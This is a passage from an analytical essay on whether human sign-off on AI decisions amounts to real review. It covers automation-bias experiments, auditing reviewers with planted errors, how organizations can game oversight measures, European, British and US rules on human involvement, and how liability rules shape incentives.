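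The documents that UnitedHealth must hand over could provide similar evidence. If employees who departed from nH Predict got worse evaluations or lower pay, it would be hard to believe the company wanted their independent judgment. If they departed from it often and without penalty, UnitedHealth's description of the tool as a guide would be much more convincing. Even penalties would not necessarily mean the company feared blame, because an insurer that only wanted to save money could also discourage disagreement. Messages in which managers discussed how human approval would look to a court or regulator would be better evidence of that fear.

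Killoran and Park propose treating public blame of AI as a sign of what went wrong instead of dismissing it as scapegoating. They suggest, for example, that a system may have taken over too much of a person's authority when people complain that it overruled them or that they couldn't intervene. If an organization's own reviewers make such complaints, their approval is probably nominal, whatever the reason for requiring it.

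Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues (2026) also test the motive directly. Their paper, *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats' Preferences for the use of AI*, describes two experiments within a survey of municipal officials in Germany and Switzerland. They were still collecting data when they presented the design in April 2026, so it includes hypotheses but no results.

In the first experiment, officials will choose between hypothetical AI systems, as in the survey suggested earlier for hospital managers. This avoids asking them to admit to a selfish motive. The researchers will test whether officials give up fairness and accountability in return for protection from blame, whether they want human oversight for everyone or only for some groups of citizens, and whether a heavy workload makes them prefer less human accountability.

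The second experiment concerns situations with serious consequences and a risk of public backlash. Hemesath and colleagues expect officials in these situations to hand more authority to AI, because its opacity makes it harder to trace a decision to them. If they are right, some officials who fear blame would neither restrict AI nor sign its decisions, because they would rather have no human name on a risky decision than their own.

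Officials face no consequences for their choices in a survey, so the results may not predict what they would do at work. Also varying who has to sign could help show why officials want a signature. Officials who think human approval prevents errors should value it about equally whether they or a colleague must give it, apart from the extra work. Those who want it mainly when a colleague signs are more likely to be looking for protection from blame.

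## How to tell real review from a signature

A creditworthy applicant whom the model refuses needs a reviewer who would catch the mistake, whatever the lender's reason for requiring a signature. The model refuses about 4,200 applicants a month, about 200 of them wrongly, so roughly ten of each day's 200 refusals are mistakes. A reviewer can correct some of those ten but can also overturn some of the 190 correct refusals. Review reduces errors only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, and a log of signatures doesn't show either number.

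### Why reviewers miss errors

Mistakes are harder to find when they are rare. Even with thirteen reviewers, each reads about 15 files a day and sees roughly three wrongful refusals every four days. If the model makes a tenth as many mistakes, each reviewer sees one in about three weeks. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI system rarely errs, and then miss the few errors it does make.

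Experienced people miss errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

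Heavy workloads make this worse, because agreeing is usually quicker than disagreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-aided pathology, medical professionals gave the AI system's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and relied on it more under time limits. Bad advice influenced them less than good advice, but they never fully ignored it. A loan reviewer who can approve the AI system's recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to overrule it faces both extra effort and time pressure when disagreeing.

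Reviewers may also lack information about the AI system. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a study of 272 people that compared five ways of telling them how well an AI system performs. People made better decisions when they were shown how the system had done on similar past cases, especially when it was confident and wrong. Stating its overall accuracy, the most common method, did not improve their decisions. A loan reviewer would therefore probably gain little from hearing that the model is 95% accurate, and more from hearing that it wrongly refused three of the last ten applicants like this one.

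A supporting citation can make bad advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 71% of questions correctly on their own and 83% with help from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. When the model gave a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted its correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But physicians who had been right resisted its incorrect advice 35% of the time, down from 92%.

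### How general is automation bias?

Earlier evidence from the Netherlands suggests otherwise. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports two experiments with citizens (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

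This is good evidence against a special deference to machines, at least for this kind of decision. People may still defer too much to advice from any source, which would be just as bad for a wrongly refused applicant. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc surveyed them soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them more careful.

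Medical studies also vary in how much clinicians rely on AI advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that clinicians, mostly nurses, accepted half of an AI system's incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted those recommendations less. It contrasts this with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice in general. Training does not seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with AI training scored 85% with error-free advice and 73% when researchers had planted errors in it.

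Telling reviewers to be more suspicious may also lead them to overturn correct decisions. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) tested people with deliberately misleading advice, which cut their accuracy from 51% to 34% on an art task and from 51% to 44% on a dermatology task. People who did best against misleading advice on the art task tended to do worse when the advice was right. A reviewer who catches many of the lender's ten daily mistakes might therefore also overturn many of its correct refusals.

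### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI system

The most direct recent test of review comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). The researchers asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and none of the last ten.

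The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the system was always wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, they must have overruled it 58% of the time and accepted its wrong answer the other 42%. They did much better than the failing system but worse than physicians working unaided. Half of the participants recorded their own judgment before seeing the AI system's answer, and those first judgments stayed about as accurate throughout.

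Schlicker and colleagues expected that judging before seeing the AI system's answer would help people catch errors. It made no difference overall, and in the last block the group that judged first did worse (52%, against 65% for those who saw the answer first). This may be because these participants lost confidence in their judgment, even though it was as good as before. They had heard that the system was 96% accurate and may have taken each disagreement with it as a sign that they were wrong.

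Whether reviewers form a view before seeing the AI's advice seems to matter in some other settings. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to AI advice when they saw it before forming a view, particularly when a language model explained its answer. So it would be premature to give up on having reviewers judge first. In the experiment described earlier, mock jurors were also more lenient toward a radiologist who did so.

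Few physicians realized the system was failing. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 mentioned a decline without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes. The decline was unusually steep, and in the last block the sound did not match the picture on the screen. Real malfunctions may be subtler, though they may also last long enough for somebody to notice.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should also monitor systems, since they can see patterns across many cases. At the lender, a reviewer reading 15 files a day might not notice if the model began refusing twice as many applicants from one town, but a colleague comparing monthly totals probably would.

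### Reviewers with only one option

Many reviewers can only accept or reject what the system proposes. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how such limits affect performance and felt responsibility. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to choose an action in each. The screen always showed six actions, but a decision aid left six, four, two or one of them available. Participants could also reject everything. In the first nine emergencies, the aid never removed the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash.

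People with one available action made the best and fastest decisions in the first nine rounds. They felt less responsible for the crash, but did not hold the developer more responsible. Their better performance in those rounds doesn't show whether they could catch errors, because approving whatever the aid proposed was always correct, and automatic approval would have done as well.

With two actions to choose from, people felt about as responsible as with six, but their decisions were no better than with six. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", such as one sensible option and one plainly bad one. An employer could make a reviewer feel responsible in this way without giving her real influence over the result. Reviewers' sense of responsibility is therefore poor evidence of real review. (The participants were not drone experts and no real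 drone crashed, so professionals might feel differently.)

### Twice as much code to check

Software is a useful example of review under heavy volume because programmers usually review each other's changes before adding them to a product. Suppose a company orders its developers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes per developer doubles, and the share that the company later undoes does not rise.

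A stable revert rate would be evidence against the fear that quality must collapse when reviewers have twice as much to check. It would be much weaker evidence that the reviewers were catching errors, because the rate could also have stayed stable if the AI-written code needed less correction or automated tests caught the problems.

A count of reverts also includes only the problems that somebody noticed and chose to undo. A programmer can fix a fault with a new change instead, and a security flaw may stay hidden for years. Even if the share of changes reverted stays at 2%, a company that goes from 1,000 changes to 2,000 will revert 40 instead of 20. To find out what the reviewers contributed, the company would need to count the faults they caught before a change went in, or plant faults and count how many they caught.

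### When the AI system does better alone

In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI system was right 90% of the time and the physicians using it were right 81% of the time. A physician who approved every AI answer would therefore have been more accurate than the average physician who thought about the answers.

Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces errors only if

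*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the system is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its errors, she improves accuracy only if she changes fewer than 5.6% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the limit falls to 0.5%. The physicians' 81% accuracy implies that they spoiled between 10% and 21% of the right answers, depending on how many wrong ones they fixed. A physician who fixed every error would still have lowered accuracy by spoiling more than 11% of the right answers.

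Review might still be worth having in case the system breaks down. The physicians' involvement lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the system worked well and raised it by 58 when the system failed completely. If every mistake counts equally, their involvement would be worthwhile only if the system spent more than about 13% of its time in total failure. A hospital that detected such a failure within a day and switched the system off would do better than one that relied on review.

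Medical Economics describes an August 2026 opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA* in which Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that this pattern is general. They write that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also does better than the two together, and that having people correct its errors is likely to make results worse. They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

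The word "consistently" matters because a system can have the best average and still fail badly for one group of patients, and reviewers who know where it fails could add a lot. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) agrees that AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning, but notes that such tests don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. In the study of 46 physicians, physicians with AI also clearly did better than physicians alone, so an organization that can't use AI by itself may have good reason to have people work with it.

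Where AI alone performs better, checking every output wastes reviewers' time, even if they do it carefully. The lender could stop having its thirteen reviewers approve 200 refusals a day. Most of them could instead hear appeals, in which applicants supply facts the model never had, and the rest could study random samples and the cases that are hardest for the model.

When an AI agent takes many small steps, reviewing each one would defeat the purpose of using it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. They propose that she set its rules in advance, including when it must stop and ask her, then inspect its records and revise the rules. Her effort can then affect many decisions at once. But a rulebook that nobody revises can also be oversight theater,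 and Baum and colleagues discuss the risk of an illusion of control.

### Five measures and how to game them

An outside auditor can begin by asking whether real review was possible. According to a commentary summarized in Duke Health's *Comment*, a reviewer needs knowledge, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene. A reviewer could have all of these and still approve everything, so the auditor also needs to measure what the reviewer does.

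| Measure | What it can reveal | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | Leave files open while doing something else |
| Override rate | Reviewers who approve everything | Overrule some cases at random |
| Correctness of overrides | Whether reviewers' changes improve decisions | Overrule only the most obvious mistakes |
| Detection of planted errors | The share of known mistakes that reviewers catch | Plant easy errors, or warn the reviewers |
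| Authority to stop the system | Whether reviewers can act on a wider failure | Grant it on paper and punish anyone who uses it |

The time a reviewer spends on a case is most useful for ruling out real review. Nobody can read a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, the average review time alleged at Cigna, but a reviewer who spends half an hour on a file may still be looking only for reasons to agree with the model.

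Planted errors have a known right answer, which ordinary cases lack. Suppose an auditor takes 100 old applications from customers who repaid their loans in full, changes the names and dates, attaches a refusal to each, and mixes them into a month's files. The lender removes them before any letters go out. The table compares three invented teams of reviewers, assuming they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones. The last three columns leave out the planted files.

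| Team | Planted errors caught | Overrides | Correct overrides | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs nearly everything | 4 of 100 | 8 | 8 (100%) | 192 |
| Reads the files | 60 of 100 | 160 | 120 (75%) | 120 |
| Overrules at random | 4 of 100 | 160 | 8 (5%) | 344 |

The team that overrules at random leaves more wrong decisions than the 200 the model would have left without review. Its override rate is about 3.8%, the same as that of the team that reads the files. The team that signs nearly everything looks best if teams are judged by the share of their overrides that are correct, because it changes only the eight most obvious mistakes. A test with planted errors identifies both bad teams, but a team that overturned every refusal would catch all 100. The auditor therefore has to check both how many planted errors a team catches and what share of its overrides are correct.

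The test needs to be large. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%, but if they catch 6 of 10, it could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The planted files also need to resemble the model's real mistakes. The lender once approved these old customers, so their applications are probably stronger than those the model wrongly refuses. The reviewers' 60% would then overstate how many real mistakes they catch. Refusals that applicants later overturned on appeal might make harder and fairer tests.

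If the head of lending runs the test and chooses the files and the week, she can pick easy files and tell her staff to be careful that week. An outside auditor who chooses both without warning is much harder to fool. The auditor might not have to visit every lender every year, because in the earlier model a 29% chance of exposure was enough to make real review the cheaper choice.

Judging whether overrides are correct is difficult because the evidence is one-sided. A lender learns whether a refused applicant would repay only if the reviewer overturns the refusal. In medicine, later tests can sometimes show whether the clinician or the AI was right. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Reviewers could game this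 too, by entering careless first answers to make their later corrections look impressive.

To check whether reviewers have the authority to stop the system, the auditor could ask an ordinary reviewer to halt the model's refusals on a normal afternoon and time how long it takes. She should also find out what happened to the last person who halted them outside a test. If the backlog counted against that person's targets, few colleagues will do the same. Even real authority to stop the system is of limited use if reviewers, like most of the physicians, don't notice that anything is wrong.

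### Doubts among financial regulators

Some financial regulators have begun to doubt that human approval of individual outputs is a good safeguard. Alexander (May 2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested it was more important to retain overall accountability.

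In a June consultation report, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight among the misconceptions that can weaken oversight. It also calls real-time human monitoring of AI agents impractical as their use grows. The FSB still considers human approval of every decision appropriate where accuracy matters more than speed. One of its examples is approving health insurance claims, though the allegations against Cigna concern that kind of work.

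The report distinguishes meaningful oversight from "nominal" oversight. It recommends rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions, tracking how often they overrule the system, and investigating those who always approve an agent's recommendations. The last suggestion needs care because if a system makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, almost the same rate as someone who approves everything without reading it. Organizations could tell the two apart by planting errors and checking which reviewers catch them.

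Firms have raised similar doubts. At three roundtables in late 2025, several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do (Bank of England, 2026). In February, one member of the Bank's Artificial Intelligence Consortium was concerned that errors may become difficult to detect as AI use increases (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). At the June meeting, members suggested simulated crises, or wargaming, as an alternative where human approval is impractical (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). These are the views of members and firms, not the Bank, and firms would save money if regulators required fewer reviewers.

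The officials' emphasis on overall accountability could matter more to the head of lending than any particular form of review. If her regulator judged her by how many creditworthy applicants the lender turned away, regardless of who signed the letters, a reviewer who caught eight mistakes a month would do very little to protect her from blame.

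## Laws that require human review and how they define it

Many laws require a person to approve individual AI outputs or reward organizations that have someone do so, though financial regulators may doubt the value of this approval. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a British report by LOTI, a technology group for London's councils, and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two legal roles for human review. It can be a duty in itself, and it can determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated" and is therefore subject to extra rules.

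An organization that wants to avoid those extra rules has a reason to add a person even if no law requires one. The head of lending would look for the cheapest human involvement that counts. If clicking "approve" is enough, she needs one employee for all 200 daily refusals. But if the reviewer must read the file and be able to change the result, and an inspector might check, she has to hire thirteen reviewers or accept the extra rules.

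### Article 22 and token involvement

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, contains the best-known rule of this kind. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a loan refusal does. The article allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it or if the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on contract or consent must still let the person get human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

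European regulators interpret "solely" in Article 22 to include automated decisions that a lender's employee merely signs. They took this position before the GDPR applied, in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a page from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), summarizes the main points. An organization can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and an employee who routinely applies automatic profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

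The organization should also record in its data protection impact assessment how much humans are involved and at what stage. That record is weak evidence of real review, because the assessment describes how a process is supposed to work and can soon be out of date.

### What the courts made of it

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered human involvement in Uber's decisions to close some drivers' accounts little more than symbolic. Uber had suspected the drivers, who worked in Britain and Portugal, of fraud, and said that a team of employees in Kraków had reviewed their cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, or that anyone had spoken to the drivers.

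The ruling matters most for the burden of proof. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human made a decision. A refused applicant who had to prove that the lender's review was nominal would nearly always lose. Requiring the lender to prove that its review was real makes that difficulty count against the lender instead, and gives it a reason to keep better evidence than a log of signatures.

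The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the lender could not explain the score.

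Laux and Ruschemeier take the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated even when the person responsible has real power to decide differently, as long as the machine's output is decisive. It isn't settled how far this applies to a lender that runs its own model and employs its own reviewers. Under a broad reading, a court that looked only at how often the outcome followed the model might conclude that a perfect reviewer wasn't deciding anything, because such a reviewer would rarely overrule an accurate model.

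### The fine on Uber

On August 21, 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform people about the use of their data. The fine is the second-largest ever under European privacy law, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*.

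Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers.

The fine shows less about how regulators treat nominal sign-off than its size suggests. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, writes that the software deactivated these accounts with no human review, so the regulator did not punish Uber for using a reviewer who approved everything. A company that reads only the headline could respond by hiring one person to approve every deactivation. It would then be in roughly the position that Uber defended unsuccessfully in the Amsterdam case, although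 that loss cost Uber far less than €825 million.

The penalty also came late, eight years after the conduct began and four years after the investigated period ended. Uber has appealed, and three earlier Dutch fines against the company remain unresolved. A manager who set up such a system in 2018 could easily have changed jobs before anyone had to pay.

### The AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act requires human review of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. It splits this duty between the developer, which the Act calls the provider, and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight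 to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the Act explicitly assigns this duty only to the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions but not the reviewer's workload, working conditions or training. For example, the developer of the lender's model could display a warning about over-reliance on every file, but could not stop the head of lending from assigning the reviewer 200 files a day.

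Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a mere notice. A notice may not achieve much, since even physicians with AI training did much worse in the experiment described earlier when the advice contained errors. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading of the law. Since Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, they think providers should have to show that their measures reduce automation bias, and deployers should share the duty for the causes of bias they control. This reading is plausible, but no court has adopted it yet.

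Even on the strict interpretation, a violation would be hard to prove. One bad approval doesn't establish automation bias, and re-creating the reviewers' working conditions in an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers knew about the bias and the time stamps on their decisions.

Sometimes it isn't even clear what the right decision was. They give the example of a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness standard of 80%. A reviewer could still judge the selection fair. The provider's standard would not bind her, because European discrimination law does not use a fixed percentage. An inspector who wanted to penalize her for approving the selection would first have to show that it was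 unfair.

Under Article 6(3), a provider can also keep a system in a sensitive area out of the high-risk category by deciding for itself that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act sets no standard for that human's role and that no authority checks the provider's decision before the system goes on sale. The lender's developer could not use this exemption, since a system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk. Complying with the AI Act would not necessarily satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, because a trained and properly authorized reviewer might still defer to the model.

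None of the high-risk oversight duties applies yet, because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will start on December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as lending and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) goes too far in complaining that nobody says exactly how to enforce the required oversight. It also complains that nobody says exactly how to provide that oversight, and neither of the Act's articles on oversight sets a minimum time per decision or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

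### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote Article 22 of it. Under the new rules, which took full effect on February 5, 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that particular kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful.

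The Act also gave organizations less reason to avoid the rule. They may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, though strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In return, they must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. The lender could therefore stop requiring signatures, openly let the model refuse loans, and assign its reviewers to handle challenges.

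The British approach would be much cheaper for the lender. If 5% of refused applicants asked for a human review, staff would have about 210 files a month to review instead of 4,200, which at half an hour each is less than one full-time job. But if wrongly refused applicants were no more likely to ask than others, only ten of the month's 200 wrongful refusals would reach a reviewer. The approach removes much of the reason to have someone sign decisions without reviewing them, but its safeguard protects only the applicants who ask for a review.

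The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, proposes a demanding test for organizations that claim human involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should assess the decision early enough to affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. The test applies to every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions had no human involvement. The organization should also record how the person was involved.

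The ICO has already compared this standard with hiring practice. Its report *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from over 30 employers who agreed to talk to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* says that most of these employers thought their software only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that the software was making the decisions. Managers often had a dashboard of scores and were unlikely to look at the low-scoring candidates.

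In one case study, software rates each job candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the reds' rejections solely automated. The same manager can therefore provide real review for one candidate and nominal sign-off for another. The lender's single reviewer could face the same problem with every file, because all of them are reds.

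The employers volunteered, and the ICO stresses that this was not an audit, so the findings don't show how common the problem is in Britain, but they do cast doubt on what organizations say about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's costs and benefits, cites a survey in which 84% of organizations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. It also notes that many organizations call their systems "decision support", and concludes that full automation is rare because people remain involved. The recruitment findings suggest that some of these organizations have instead automated their decisions without realizing or admitting it.

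The Act uses a much weaker definition for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approves everything without reading it has had that opportunity, so the law would count her involvement.

### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulator took a similar approach to Britain's but wrote the test into the rules themselves. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions about consumers. As Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes them, human involvement requires a reviewer to

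- know how to interpret and use the technology's output;
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The signer with 200 files and only a score on her screen would fail the condition about analysis, no matter how much authority she had. A reviewer who skimmed each file for two minutes would be a harder case, because the rules set no minimum effort. Unlike the British draft, they also don't require reviewers to understand the system's limitations, so a reviewer might know how to use a score but not when it is likely to be wrong.

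An earlier draft would have given businesses less reason to add a reviewer. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that "substantially" facilitates a human decision, which included producing a score that a person used as a key factor. Under that draft, the lender would have had to follow the rules even with thirteen excellent reviewers, much as it would under a broad interpretation of SCHUFA. Under the final version, the rules don't apply to a business with enough human involvement, which, as National Law Review observes, spares it the work of complying. Consumers then lose the right to opt out in some situations and to learn how the technology affected the decision.

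The narrower version rewards real review more than the draft would have, since a business that pays for it gets something in return. It also rewards a convincing imitation. Which effect is larger depends on whether the agency tests claims of human involvement. The agency's board approved the rules in July 2025, and they were due to take effect from January 1, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope*. Businesses already using such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply with this part, so there has been nothing to enforce yet. (Many loan applications will fall outside the rules anyway, because a federal financial privacy law covers the data.)

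### Doctors who must decide insurance denials

Some American states do not let health insurers avoid human review when they deny care as medically unnecessary. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI systems from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

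These laws specify what the reviewer must consider as well as what she must be able to do. The reviews alleged at Cigna would have been far too quick to meet that standard. Usefully, the laws restrict only denials, so an insurer can still let software approve claims.

As state insurance laws, these statutes generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, or to coverage decisions under Medicare Advantage, the federal program in the UnitedHealth case. "Independent medical judgment" is a demanding standard, but an insurer could simply have its doctors sign a statement containing that phrase for every denial. Neither statute requires the insurer to test whether its doctors catch wrong recommendations.

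### Who would notice

Most of these definitions would exclude a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. They differ more in what evidence an organization must keep and who might inspect it.

| Rule | Evidence of review | Who inspects | A reviewer who approves everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Enough to demonstrate compliance, including an impact assessment | National data protection authorities and courts | Does not count, so Article 22 still applies |
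| EU AI Act | The system's automatic logs, kept for at least six months | National market surveillance authorities; usually financial supervisors for banks | Unclear, since she may have the required training and authority |
| UK 2025 Act | A record of the person's part in the decision, under the draft guidance | The ICO | Does not count, so the safeguards apply |
| California privacy rules | No particular record in the definition | The privacy agency and the state attorney general | Does not count, because she analyzed nothing |
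| California and Arizona insurance laws | Claim records; California also requires the software to be open to inspection | State health plan and insurance regulators | Breaks the law |

A log of what the AI system did can satisfy a record-keeping duty without showing what the reviewer did. The British draft comes closest to requiring useful evidence, but a ticked box could still count as "a record of how the human was involved". None of the rules requires an organization to test its reviewers with planted errors or to measure how many errors they catch.

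Inspection is probably a greater weakness than the definitions. The ICO recognized nominal sign-off from voluntary conversations and some documents, which suggests that inspectors can often find it fairly easily. But in its report on hiring, the ICO called on employers to improve and did not penalize them. The consultation on its guidance closed on May 29, 2026, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13, still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. In June, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported a threat of legal action over accusations that the regulator had ignored thousands of data protection complaints.

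Complaints are a poor way to find cases where an employee signed off on an automated decision without reviewing it. Uber's drivers knew that they had lost their accounts, and 171 of them complained. But a loan applicant who receives a refusal letter with an employee's name on it has no reason to suspect that the employee never opened the file.

If inspections are rare, fines must be very large to deter nominal sign-off. In the earlier model, nominal sign-off saved the organization 51,000 units a year compared with real review. If a regulator inspected one organization in 100 each year and always recognized nominal sign-off, the fine would have to exceed 5.1 million units to remove that advantage, about 17 times the harm that the organization's errors cause in a year. If the regulator inspected one in ten, a fine of just over 510,000 units would be enough.

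## Liability rules compared by the behavior they reward

Inspectors rarely check how carefully an organization reviews its AI system's output. People harmed by a mistake have more reason to investigate, provided they can win compensation. Rules on who pays for harm might therefore work better than rules requiring human review. They can also backfire, because an organization will look for the cheapest way to avoid paying, which may be to review the output more carefully, merely have someone sign off on it, or not use AI at all.

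The earlier model, with 10,000 decisions a year and 1,000 units of harm per error, can show which of these each rule would reward. The table gives each arrangement's yearly cost to the organization.

| Who pays for errors | People alone | AI alone | Nominal sign-off | Real review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame shares as before | 250,000 | 240,000 | 69,000 | 120,000 | Nominal sign-off |
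| The reviewer instead of the organization | 250,000 | 240,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 | Nominal sign-off |
| The deployer if careless, and courts recognize real review | 250,000 | 240,000 | 246,000 | 120,000 | Real review |
| The deployer, for every AI error | 250,000 | 300,000 | 305,000 | 280,000 | People alone |
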